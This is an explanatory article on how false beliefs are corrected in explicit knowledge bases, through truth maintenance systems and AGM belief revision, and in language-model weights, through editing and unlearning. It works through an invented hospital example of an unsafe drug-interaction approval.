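# Correcting False Beliefs in Explicit Knowledge Bases and in Neural Network Weights

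## What a false belief is in a knowledge base and in a neural network

An AI system that answers questions or makes decisions relies on stored beliefs, some of which will be false. What a person can do about a false one depends on where the system keeps it. A belief can be a readable entry, such as a line in a drug database, which a pharmacist can look up, change or delete. It can also exist only as a pattern in the weights of a neural network, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up many facts in training, but their weights contain no readable line about a given medicine. Programmers have been able to update stored entries for about as long as there have been computers, and in the late 1970s computer scientists built programs that also record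 which conclusions depend on which entries. Work on changing single facts in the weights of language models dates from about 2020.

### Facts as entries

An explicit store is any readable collection of facts or documents that a system consults, such as a table of drug interactions or a folder of clinical guidelines. The most regular stores write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (Paris, capital of, France). W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the newest version of the web's standard format for triples, treats asserting a triple as claiming that it is true. A false belief in such a store can therefore be defined exactly as an asserted triple that does not hold in the world. The standard also allows a store to mention a triple without asserting it. For example, a store can record that Bob claims Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting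 that it is. This is useful for corrections, because a hospital may want to keep a record of what an old leaflet claimed after it has stopped trusting the leaflet.

A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples, sometimes with rules for deriving new ones. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a network whose nodes represent things and whose edges represent relations between them. The term dates back to at least 1972 but became common after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Volunteers maintain open graphs such as Wikidata, and companies such as Amazon and Bloomberg keep private ones.

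A knowledge base needs rules to express statements that cover many things at once. A single edge can express "Santiago is the capital of Chile" but not "all capitals are cities". From these two statements, the system can infer that Santiago is a city without anyone entering it. A fact that someone enters directly is a base fact, and one that the system infers from others is a derived fact. Philosophers who study how beliefs should change make much the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), models built on a belief base automatically drop a merely derived belief once it loses its support. Real software need not work this way, since W3C does not require programs to detect contradictions or to make available all the consequences of their triples.

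Take an invented hospital assistant that checks prescriptions. It holds three beliefs that bear on a patient, P, who is about to go home:

1. Drug D does not interact with blood thinner B.
2. Patient P takes B.
3. A patient may take a drug that interacts with nothing they take.

Beliefs 1 and 2 are base facts, and belief 3 is a rule. Belief 1 needs its own triple, (D, does not interact with, B), because a missing edge in a knowledge graph usually means only that the information is incomplete. B is the only medicine on P's chart. The assistant infers that P may take D, and from that it infers that P's discharge plan, which prescribes D, is approved.

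Belief 1 is false because D and B together can cause serious bleeding. The assistant's reasoning is correct, since belief 2 is true, the rule is sensible, and both conclusions follow. But the conclusions are still unsafe, and neither is an entry that a person typed in and might remember to check.

### Facts as weights

Now suppose the assistant is a language model trained on a large body of text, many pages of which described D as safe with blood thinners. Parametric knowledge is what a network can output from its weights alone, without being given the information in its input. Belief 2 would rarely be parametric, since a hospital would normally put P's chart into the input, but belief 1 easily could be. The rule may not exist as a sentence anywhere in the system; the model may just tend to approve drugs in cases like this one.

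Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running list of numbers for each token. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then works on each token separately. In an idealised example of recall from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the tokens of a name combine into a feature for Michael Jordan, and that feature activates "plays basketball" through the feed-forward weights. Attention later moves the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

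This picture suggests that each fact is stored in a specific place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested that in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 factual prompts on each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They overwrote the model's representation of Merkel at some layers with its representation of Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They then looked for a set of layers that was enough to keep the answer "German" but would not be if any layer were dropped. Counting the input embedding as a layer, the sets averaged about six layers in Llama, which has 32, and about eight in Qwen, which has 36. In roughly four cases out of five, a different set, usually deeper in the network, was also enough. Hochman and colleagues call the common view that facts sit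 in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". They do not know whether a model uses the backup sets in ordinary operation or whether these are leftovers of training. Model families also seem to differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early feed-forward layers badly impaired recall in most GPT-type models, while early attention layers played the central role in most Qwen models.

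"Belief" must therefore be defined more loosely for a network than for a knowledge base. A network believes that D is safe with B to the extent that it answers and acts as if this were true, across different wordings and in tasks that never raise the question directly. The belief can be partial, since a model may answer a pharmacist's question correctly and still draft a discharge letter that assumes the wrong answer.

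At least part of a model's parametric knowledge can be written out as triples. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) started from a single name, the engineer Vannevar Bush, drew facts from GPT-4.1, and followed the new names that came up for ten steps. This produced 100 million triples at a cost of $14,136. In a hand check of 100 triples, 75% were correct and 14% incorrect, and the rest were mostly too garbled to judge. For *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a later graph of 38 million triples, human checkers found 94.5% of a sample true and 2.0% false. Some of the difference may come from the checking method, because the share of true triples fell to 80% when the judge could not see a description of each triple's subject. Even a 2% error rate would mean about 760,000 false triples in the graph. Such a graph is only a copy of what the model produced, so deleting the line about D and B from it would not change the model.

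### Correcting, updating, deleting, and removing a capability

People use "fixing what the model knows" to describe at least four different tasks, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

Correcting an error means replacing a belief that was wrong all along, while updating means replacing one that was right until the world changed. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) sets out this distinction and gives a rise in an employee's salary as a typical update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why the logic differs. Someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she learns that there is a book, she can conclude that there is no magazine. But if she learns that somebody has since put a book there, she can't conclude this, because the magazine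 may have been there the whole time.

The hospital faces the same difference. If D has always interacted with B, then every patient whom the assistant ever cleared for both drugs needs a second look. If P came off B on Tuesday, belief 2 is out of date, but it was true on Monday and Monday's decisions do not become mistakes. The two changes can also undo each other's effects. Once the hospital corrects belief 1, the conclusion that P may take D has to go. Once P stops taking B, it can come back, this time for a good reason. (Doctors would want to wait until B had left P's blood, which the rule as written ignores.)

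Deleting a fact is different again, because the fact may be true and nothing replaces it. P might ask the hospital to erase the information that she takes B. In an explicit store someone can remove the triple, though a standing order for clotting tests might still reveal that she takes it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network's parameters offer no clean way to find and delete one piece of information. In practice, "removal" usually means training a new model on data that leaves the item out. This is expensive, and it doesn't determine what the new model will produce. For example, a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still generate something that looks like him. The paper therefore separates removal, which concerns the influence of training data on the weights, from suppression, which concerns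 the outputs.

Removing knowledge from a network is usually called unlearning, but the meaning of the term is disputed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to use "machine unlearning" only for the guarantee that a changed model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without a precisely specified part of the training data. A model that merely refuses to answer does not meet that test. In AI safety, however, the term commonly covers any change meant to remove certain knowledge from a trained network. *KUDA* (2026) contrasts unlearning in this wider sense with model editing, which changes a trained network so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. Unlearning provides no replacement answer, and *KUDA* links that lack to severe damage to the model's general usefulness.

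Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The training data doesn't determine which related statements a deletion should cover, so someone has to decide, and sensible people might disagree.

Removing a capability goes furthest, since a capability may not correspond to any list of facts. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that a developer has trained, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The developer could make it refuse all of those problems without removing the mathematical skill it gained from them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with dangerous skills. A model that has lost a particular route for making a chemical may work it out again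 from the ordinary chemistry it retains. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be an assistant that can plan how to harm a patient with common medicines. A pharmacist also needs every drug interaction that the assistant would use, so deleting the interactions one by one would ruin the prescription checker well before it made the assistant safe.

### What a safe method has to deliver

Approaches to correcting false beliefs face three demands. Auditing comes first because the others are hard to verify without it. An auditor should be able to find out what the system believes, on what grounds, and what anyone has changed. If P is readmitted with a bleed, the hospital needs to know whether the assistant relied on belief 1, which other patients it cleared on the same basis, and whether the supplier's promised fix is in place. Privacy law raises a similar problem. Barez and colleagues note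 that legal rules assume data is either deleted or not, while existing checks on a network give only probabilistic assurance that knowledge has gone.

After a correction, a consistent system should drop conclusions that rested only on the false belief and keep everything else, including conclusions with other support. This matters because false beliefs usually harm people through the conclusions drawn from them. Here, the approved discharge plan puts P at risk. An assistant that now correctly states that D interacts with B but still sends P home with both is arguably more dangerous than before, because it will pass a test of the corrected fact. Researchers were slow to measure this problem in neural networks. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports that most earlier evaluations of editing used small benchmarks and did not examine how an edit spreads to the facts that depend on it.

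Removing hazardous knowledge differs from correcting a false belief because the knowledge is usually true, which is why it is dangerous. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) argued that a general-purpose system would be safer without the capabilities that help malicious users make explosives, biological or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. The report's ideal was that the unwanted behaviour should stay gone under deliberate attempts to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as questions in a foreign language, and after a small amount of further training. Methods at the time often did not achieve this. Removal can also conflict with auditing, because a log entry that records exactly what someone deleted still contains the hazardous knowledge.

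Researchers have proposed three main ways to meet these demands. The first is to keep knowledge in explicit records and store a justification with each derived fact. The justification lists the facts and the rule that the derived fact came from, so that a program can withdraw or restore conclusions when base facts change. The second is to leave the knowledge in the network and change the weights directly, by editing or unlearning. The third is to use a network to handle language and an external store to hold the facts, which the system looks up when it needs them.

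## The case for explicit records: truth maintenance

Deleting a false triple is easy, but it doesn't remove the conclusions a system has already drawn from it. If a pharmacist deleted belief 1 from the hospital assistant, P's discharge plan would still be on file as approved. A truth maintenance system records why each derived fact is in the store and withdraws the fact when those reasons no longer hold. Jon Doyle designed the best-known early one as a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes its basic operation as attaching a justification to a fact. The case for explicit records rests largely on what a program can do with those justifications.

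### How Doyle's system works

A reasoning program of this kind has two parts. The reasoner draws inferences, for example by applying belief 3 to patient P, and the truth maintenance system records each one. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes Doyle's version of this system as an independent module that could serve general problem solvers. The reasoner treats "P may take D" as a statement about a patient and a drug, but the truth maintenance system needs no medical knowledge because it treats the statement as a single symbol with links to other symbols.

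Each fact has a node, and each inference has a justification. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the simplest kind of justification in Doyle's system as two lists, an IN list of facts that the conclusion needs and an OUT list of facts that would defeat it. A justification is valid when every node on its IN list is labeled IN and every node on its OUT list is labeled OUT. A node is labeled IN if at least one of its justifications is valid, and OUT otherwise. OUT therefore means that the system has no valid grounds for a fact, not that the fact is false. If the assistant had no information about D and B, "D interacts with B" and "D does not interact with B" would both be OUT.

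OUT lists let a system make assumptions and drop them when something defeats them. The hospital assistant makes two assumptions. It accepts belief 1, which came from an old leaflet, unless it has reason to believe that D interacts with B. It also treats P's chart as complete, so it accepts that she takes only B unless it learns of another medicine. The table shows every node and how the labels change when a pharmacist reads a new safety notice and enters "D interacts with B".

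| Node | IN list | OUT list | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. D does not interact with B | empty | 7 | IN | OUT |
| 2. P takes B | empty | empty | IN | IN |
| 3. A patient may take a drug that interacts with nothing they take | empty | empty | IN | IN |
| 4. P takes nothing except B | empty | 8 | IN | IN |
| 5. P may take D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | empty | IN | OUT |
| 6. P's discharge plan is approved | 5 | empty | IN | OUT |
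| 7. D interacts with B | no justification until the pharmacist's entry | | OUT | IN |
| 8. P takes another medicine | no justification | | OUT | OUT |

A justification with two empty lists is always valid, so nodes 2 and 3 are premises, which stay IN until someone removes them. The pharmacist's correction spreads in four steps:

1. "D interacts with B" receives a justification with two empty lists and changes from OUT to IN.
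2. "D does not interact with B" has that node on its OUT list, so its only justification fails and it changes from IN to OUT.
3. "P may take D" needs "D does not interact with B", so it changes from IN to OUT.
4. "P's discharge plan is approved" needs "P may take D", so it changes from IN to OUT.

Nothing else depends on the approval, so the process ends there. The pharmacist entered one fact, and the system withdrew the unsafe approval without anyone having to remember it. The failed justifications stay on record. If the safety notice turns out to concern a different drug, the pharmacist can remove the justification for node 7, and the three withdrawn facts return to IN without the reasoner repeating any of its work.

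Now suppose a haematologist had already reviewed P's plan and, knowing that D and B might interact, approved it with a low dose and daily clotting tests. The plan's approval then has a second justification, whose IN list contains only "the haematologist approved this plan". When the pharmacist enters the safety notice, "D does not interact with B" and "P may take D" go OUT as before. The plan loses one justification, but the other is still valid, so its label stays IN. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) explains that the program also stops following links at that point. A pharmacy order that depended on the approved plan would therefore not change either.

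The plan should survive only if the haematologist approved it independently of the old leaflet. If she relied on the leaflet and nobody recorded this, the system would wrongly keep the plan, because a truth maintenance system can follow only the dependencies that someone has given it.

Circular reasoning causes a subtler problem. Suppose the example had no haematologist, and the reasoner had also inferred that P may take D because her approved discharge plan prescribes it. "P may take D" and "the plan is approved" would then justify each other. If a program checked only that each node had some valid justification, both could stay IN after the correction, even though neither had any other support.

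Doyle's system rules this out by requiring well-founded support. *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (Doyle, 1983) defines this formally, and the definition has two parts when every justification consists of an IN list and an OUT list. Let S be the set of nodes labelled IN. First, for any justification with IN list A, OUT list B and conclusion c, if A ⊆ S and B ∩ S = ∅, then c must be in S. Second, every node in S must have a finite argument that starts from what the user supplied and uses only earlier nodes at each step. "P may take D" and "the plan is approved" have no such argument, because each would have to come before the other, so both go OUT. A program can enforce this by clearing the labels of all nodes downstream of a change, then restoring only those it can rebuild from support outside that group.

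Some sets of justifications allow more than one labelling. If a store contains the rules "prescribe D unless E is prescribed" and "prescribe E unless D is prescribed", then either prescription can be IN, but not both. A fact whose only justification requires its own absence has no acceptable label. Beck (2017) analysed the shortcomings of systems like Doyle's and how they partly match answer set programming, a later method of reasoning from rules with exceptions.

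Doyle thought "reason maintenance" was a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance" because his program did not keep beliefs logically consistent. In the hospital's store, the safety notice makes belief 1 OUT only because someone put "D interacts with B" on belief 1's OUT list. Without that entry, the two opposite statements could both be IN, and P's plan would stay approved.

### Tracing a contradiction to its source

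A user can tell the system that certain facts conflict by creating a contradiction node, which the program tries to keep OUT. Suppose the safety notice has not yet arrived, but P has had one dose of D on the ward and her clotting test shows signs of a drug interaction. That result conflicts with the combined beliefs that D does not interact with B and that P takes nothing except B. The hospital puts the result and both beliefs on the IN list of a contradiction node, which becomes IN.

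Older programs dealt with a contradiction by undoing their most recent step and trying again. Shapiro imagines a store with 100 assertions in which the 101st exposes a contradiction. The program would withdraw number 100, then number 99, and so on, even if the mistake was number 3. Dependency-directed backtracking traces the justifications for a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and reconsiders only those. Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman introduced the technique in 1977 in a program for analysing electronic circuits. De Kleer shows how it reduces the work with a small puzzle in which a program must choose three values and each check involves a very large calculation. Trying every combination takes 24 calculations, and undoing the latest choice first takes 14. Eight of those 14 repeat earlier ones, so a program that has recorded its inferences can reuse the results.

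For P, the search leads back to two assumptions, the old leaflet and the completeness of her chart. Doyle's program then picks a culprit and uses the remaining assumptions to justify a node on the culprit's OUT list. If it picks the leaflet, it infers that D interacts with B, because P takes nothing else. If it picks the chart, it infers that P takes another medicine, because D is safe with B. A pharmacist would want to check either hypothesis. The program also records that the two assumptions conflict, so it won't make the same mistake again.

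The method finds beliefs that might be false, but it gives little help in choosing between them. Shapiro notes that one system, SNeBR, shows the user all the candidates, while researchers in belief revision have tried to state general rules for the choice. The real error may also not be among the candidates. If the laboratory had mixed up two patients' blood samples, the error would be in the test result, not in the leaflet or the chart. The program would never check the test result, because it was stored as a premise.

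### Keeping several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. Once it rejects the leaflet, it stops working out what would follow if the chart were wrong. De Kleer found this frustrating in his own field, where a program looking for the faulty part in an electronic circuit has to compare several explanations, most of which contradict one another. Such a program also has difficulty returning to an earlier set of beliefs, and during backtracking a fact can switch between IN and OUT many times before the labels settle.

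De Kleer's assumption-based system replaces IN and OUT with a list of the sets of assumptions from which it can derive each fact. Each set is called an environment, and the list is the fact's label. An environment that leads to a contradiction is called a nogood. De Kleer requires that a label contain no nogoods and that each environment in it be enough to derive the fact. The label must also cover every consistent way of deriving the fact, and it must be minimal, meaning that no environment in it contains another.

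In the hospital example, let L be the assumption that the leaflet is right, C that the chart is complete, and H that the haematologist's approval stands. Beliefs 2 and 3 are premises, so they hold in the empty environment { }, that is, whatever else is assumed. To compute a conclusion's label, the program takes one environment from the label of each fact the conclusion needs and merges them. It does this for every combination, then deletes any result that contains a nogood or a smaller environment already on the list. "P may take D" needs facts with the labels {L}, { }, { } and {C}, so its label is {L, C}. The plan's approval follows from either "P may take D" or the haematologist's decision, so its label has two environments, {L, C} and {H}. If someone later derived the approval from L, C and H together, the program would not add {L, C, H}, because {H} is already enough.

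| Fact | Label at first | After the clotting test | After the safety notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| D does not interact with B | {L} | {L} | none |
| P takes B | { } | { } | { } |
| P takes nothing except B | {C} | {C} | {C} |
| P may take D | {L, C} | none | none |
| P's discharge plan is approved | {L, C} and {H} | {H} | {H} |

The clotting test makes {L, C} a nogood. The program deletes it from every label, but {L} and {C} remain. The hospital can therefore explore both what follows if the leaflet is right and what follows if the chart is complete, and can settle the matter by asking P what else she takes. The safety notice then makes {L} a nogood, and the program deletes every environment that contains L. To test whether a fact holds under a given set of assumptions, the program only needs to check whether an environment in the fact's label is a subset of that set. Circular support needs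 no special check, because two facts that justify only each other never acquire an environment.

Withdrawing something that has no assumption of its own is much harder. If the hospital deleted a justification, the program might have to take back a nogood, restore others that it had discarded as redundant, and recheck every label in the store. De Kleer calls this a bad idea. He recommends attaching an extra assumption to anything that someone might want to retract, and then contradicting that assumption to retract it. The hospital can't know in advance which of its drug facts will turn out to be false, so it would need a separate assumption for almost every one.

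### How large the labels can grow

Tracking all those assumptions could take a lot of computation, since 1,000 of them allow 2^1000 possible environments. De Kleer still considered 1,000 practical. His program stores only the minimal environments, and he found it hard to construct a problem that forced it to consider all the possible ones unless he did an enormous amount of work just to set the problem up.

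Provan (1988) was much less optimistic in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*. His worst case asks whether an odd number of *n* switches are on. The problem can be described with only 4*n* + 1 short rules and facts. But the answer depends on every switch, so the label for "odd" has to list all 2^(*n*−1) combinations with an odd number on. There are 524,288 such combinations for 20 switches and more than 500 million for 30.

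Provan argued that this example is typical. He used an older result about Boolean expressions to show that the number of minimal sets of grounds grows exponentially for almost all of them. "Almost all" here means that the share of exceptions tends to zero as the number of variables rises. Real stores differ from random expressions, though. Most drugs are unrelated to one another, and a prescription usually depends on a few facts, so a hospital's labels might stay short. But no one could guarantee this for a large store, and Provan warned that users would often have to reformulate their problems to keep the system efficient.

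One response is to compress the labels. DeCoste and Collins (1991), in *CATMS*, wrote a program that treats a fact as an assumption when its label would otherwise grow too large. This reduces the label to a single environment, and the program works out the underlying assumptions only when a query requires them. They tested it inside a program that reasons about physical systems. On a model of a mechanical linkage, the average label shrank from 9.91 environments to 1.46, and the running time fell from 479.9 to 244.4 seconds. On a simpler model of liquid flowing between two containers, the time fell only from 36.4 to 33.5 seconds. Compression doesn't help when someone needs the full labels, as an auditor would when asking for every independent set of grounds for P's approval.

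The other reply, which Kenneth Forbus and de Kleer proposed in 1988, is to focus the search only on the assumptions that currently matter. De Kleer's related remedy for the switch problem was to find solutions one at a time. Provan objected that this meant going back to something like Doyle's approach, and that the full set of labels would still grow exponentially.

Going back to Doyle's approach may be acceptable for correcting facts. By Provan's own account, a justification-based system with simple if-then rules can update its store in time proportional to the store's size. The exponential complexity comes from tracking every combination of assumptions that could support each fact. A hospital that only wants to withdraw belief 1 and everything that rests on it doesn't need to track those combinations. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) makes a broader case for revisiting the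 algorithms of the 1970s and 1980s, whose designers cared about speed and limited memory, while the more rigorous theory that followed defines operations that are intractable in the worst case. The paper leaves the design of new implementations to later work.

### Why advocates think explicit records are safer

The argument that recorded reasons make programs more accountable is as old as truth maintenance itself. In the 1977 paper, Doyle treated justifications as the basis for explaining what a program believes. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, said that they could also help to explain the actions of "responsible" programs. In the hospital example, someone could follow the justifications back from P's approval to the leaflet, or forward from belief 1 to every other patient the assistant had cleared on the same basis.

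Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, turned this into a general standard for AI that people rely on where errors have serious consequences. Douglas Lenat spent four decades building Cyc, a large store of common-sense knowledge written in formal logic, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. They list 16 abilities a trustworthy system should have, several of which concern correction. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the answers reach basic facts, each with a known source. The system should revise its earlier answers when it receives new information. In critical applications, it might also need to contact people who received an answer it has since withdrawn. For the hospital, this would mean alerting P's ward as well as changing a label in the store.

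Cyc produces a trace of each argument, with the source of every fact and rule in it. In one example, a person sees her daughter take her first step. Cyc can conclude that the person is smiling, because a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, and people smile when someone they love achieves something. Each rule is true only by default, so the argument is strong but not a proof. Cyc therefore gathers arguments on both sides and generally prefers the more specific ones. In another example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc would conclude that Fred from Vitoria speaks Basque. By the same principle, Cyc would give a notice about D and B more weight than a general statement that D is safe with blood thinners.

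A trace can also show intermediate claims that people can test. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases and looked for chains of cause and effect that might explain them. One chain ran from a mutation to early osteoporosis and implied that the patient should also have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check against the patient database. Lenat and Marcus argue that a language model, by contrast, cannot soundly explain how it reached a conclusion or what knowledge it relied on, and is therefore unsuitable for medical decisions.

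The paper supports this with examples from a system that Lenat himself built, and it reports no trial comparing errors with and without recorded reasons. Its examples of chatbots failing at simple reasoning date from 2023 and provide little evidence about current models. But the argument about traceability does not depend on those failures, since a model can reason well and still leave no reliable record of which stored belief led to which answer. A more serious reservation is that a conclusion can have a clear trace and still be false. The hospital assistant would have had a flawless trace for P's approval on the day it sent her home with two drugs that could make her bleed. The record would have helped afterwards, when someone needed to find the leaflet and the other patients.

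### The cost of writing knowledge down

The main objection to explicit records is that people have to write them. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc's knowledge base took 2,000 person-years and contains tens of millions of assertions written by hand. Assuming 20 million assertions and a working year of 2,000 hours, each assertion took about 12 minutes. Hiring more people did not solve the problem, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

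Much of the effort in building Cyc went into facts that people normally leave unsaid. Its staff read ordinary sentences and looked for what the writer had taken for granted. A reader of "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" knows that the head belongs to the horse. The staff had to add the facts that horses have heads and barns do not, and then looked for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads". Generalising saved a lot of work. Separating 10,000 kinds of living thing pair by pair would take on the order of 100 million rules. The staff instead used the standard biological classification and a single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

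Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but said he had never managed to use it.

An expressive knowledge base is also hard to reason with. Plain triples are fast to search but cannot easily express "the nurse suspects that P's son believes aspirin is harmless". Cyc's logic can, but general reasoning in it is extremely slow, so Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem. It also had a general-purpose theorem prover as a last resort. The team switched this off about ten years before the paper, after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. Cyc stops working on a question at its time limit, so it can miss a conclusion that follows from what it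 contains, including a dangerous one.

Language models have changed how much work it takes to build a knowledge base. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate an English question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logic. The translation looked impressive at first, but it represented the date as the thing doing the touching. They proposed having a language model draft entries and Cyc check whether it could already prove or disprove each one. This check would catch a draft that contradicted Cyc's existing knowledge, but not a false statement on a subject Cyc didn't cover.

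By 2025, simple facts had become far cheaper to collect. *GPTKB v1.5*, the graph drawn from GPT-4.1, contains about 7,000 triples per dollar spent. The comparison with Cyc is loose, because Cyc's entries are mostly general rules and these are mostly single facts, but the difference in cost is very large. Accuracy was the weak point, since the makers' hand check found a 14% error rate, which would mean roughly 14 million false triples in the whole graph. A year later, *GPTKB 2.0* had an error rate of 2% in its own sample.

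Model-generated triples do not come with reasons, however. For most of them, the only justification a program could accurately record is that a certain model produced them. This would be enough to withdraw everything from a model that proved unreliable, but it would not show which facts depend on which others. Suppose a hospital filled its store this way, and the model supplied both "D does not interact with B" and "D is suitable for patients who take B". The second statement follows at least partly from the first, but the store would hold them as two unrelated base facts. If a pharmacist corrected the first, the second would stay IN, because the inference that connects them took place inside the model, or in the text it learned from, and no one recorded it.

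## Deciding which beliefs to give up

Recorded justifications help once someone has identified the false belief, but often a system learns only that one of its conclusions is wrong. Suppose a doctor enters "P must not take D" into the hospital assistant and gives no reason. The assistant had inferred the opposite from the leaflet (belief 1), the chart (belief 2) and the rule about interactions (belief 3). To keep the example short, belief 2 now means that B is the only medicine P takes.

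At least one of the three beliefs must be given up, and any two of them are compatible with the doctor's entry. As with the clotting test, the leaflet or the chart may be wrong. But both could be right and the rule wrong, since it doesn't account for allergies and P could be allergic to D. Logic does not determine which of these is the case.

### The AGM theory

The standard theory of this problem is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what a system believes as a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from it. Three operations change K:

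- Expansion, K + p, adds p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and gives up whatever would make the result inconsistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". Here p is "P must not take D". The assistant first contracts by "P may take D", giving up at least one of the leaflet, the chart and the rule. It then adds the doctor's statement, which no longer conflicts with its other beliefs.

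AGM does not prescribe one way of doing this. It lists postulates, which are conditions that any rational contraction or revision should meet. The basic ones are:

| Postulate | Contraction, K ÷ p | Revision, K * p |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its own consequences | The same |
| Success | p no longer follows, unless it is a logical truth | p is in the result |
| Inclusion | Nothing new comes in: K ÷ p ⊆ K | Nothing comes in that simply adding p would not have brought in: K * p ⊆ K + p |
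| Vacuity | If p was not in K, nothing changes | If ¬p was not in K, revision is the same as expansion |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences give the same result | The same |
| Recovery | Adding p back restores every old belief: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | none |
| Consistency | none | The result is consistent if p is |

Recovery is the only one of these contraction postulates that limits how much a system throws away. Without it, the assistant could satisfy the other five by deleting all its beliefs whenever it had to give up one.

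Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, explains that the postulates define a range of acceptable revisions, and that choosing one requires information from outside logic. The assistant could satisfy the full list of postulates by giving up the leaflet, the chart or the rule.

### Ranking beliefs

Partial meet contraction uses the outside information to choose among remainders, which are the largest subsets of the program's beliefs that do not imply the unwanted sentence. For the three beliefs as written, the remainders are {leaflet, chart}, {leaflet, rule} and {chart, rule}. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the program keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen remainders share.

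| Remainders selected | Beliefs kept | What follows with the doctor's entry |
|---|---|---|
| {chart, rule} | chart, rule | D interacts with B |
| {leaflet, rule} and {chart, rule} | rule | The leaflet or the chart is wrong, or both are |
| all three | none | Nothing beyond the entry itself |

The first choice commits the hospital to one explanation. The second would probably suit a cautious hospital better, because it gives the pharmacist two things to check, while the third loses everything. For belief sets, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that an operation satisfies the six basic contraction postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. Anyone who accepts the postulates therefore also needs a selection function.

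Gärdenfors proposed selecting which beliefs to give up by their entrenchment, a ranking based on how useful beliefs are in inquiry and deliberation. The ranking has to respect logic, so if p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, and "p and q" must be as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two.

Suppose the hospital trusts the leaflet least, the chart more and the rule most. The belief "P may take D", call it p, depends on all three and has no other support, so it ranks level with the leaflet. When the assistant gives up p, it keeps another belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. "P may take D, or the chart is right" follows from the chart alone, so it ranks at least as high as the chart, and the assistant keeps the chart. It keeps the rule for the same reason. "P may take D, or the leaflet is right" is supported only through the leaflet, so it ranks no higher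 than p, and the assistant gives up the leaflet.

Gärdenfors thought that general laws should usually outrank single facts because they explain more, so the assistant would keep the hospital's rule. But if P is allergic to D, the assistant would be keeping a faulty rule, and it would reject a correct leaflet and conclude that D interacts with B. It might then withhold D from every other patient who takes B. The quality of the outcome depends on the ranking, and Almeida and Casals point out that AGM gives little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

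### Objections to the postulates

The success postulate for revision requires a system to accept new information even when it contradicts existing beliefs. This is a poor policy when the new information is wrong, such as when a doctor has opened the wrong patient's file. Later theories allow a system to refuse an input. In Makinson's screened revision, for example, the system rejects anything that contradicts a protected core of beliefs.

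The vacuity postulate for revision implies that a system should keep all its beliefs when new information is compatible with them. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* gives a counterexample. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she stops believing that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet is French, but has no reason to doubt that Satie is French. She then learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with her current beliefs, which allow that Verdi might be French. Yet it seems reasonable for her to start doubting that Satie is French, since all three could be Italian. She can reason this way only if she remembers her earlier belief about Verdi, which an AGM belief set does not record.

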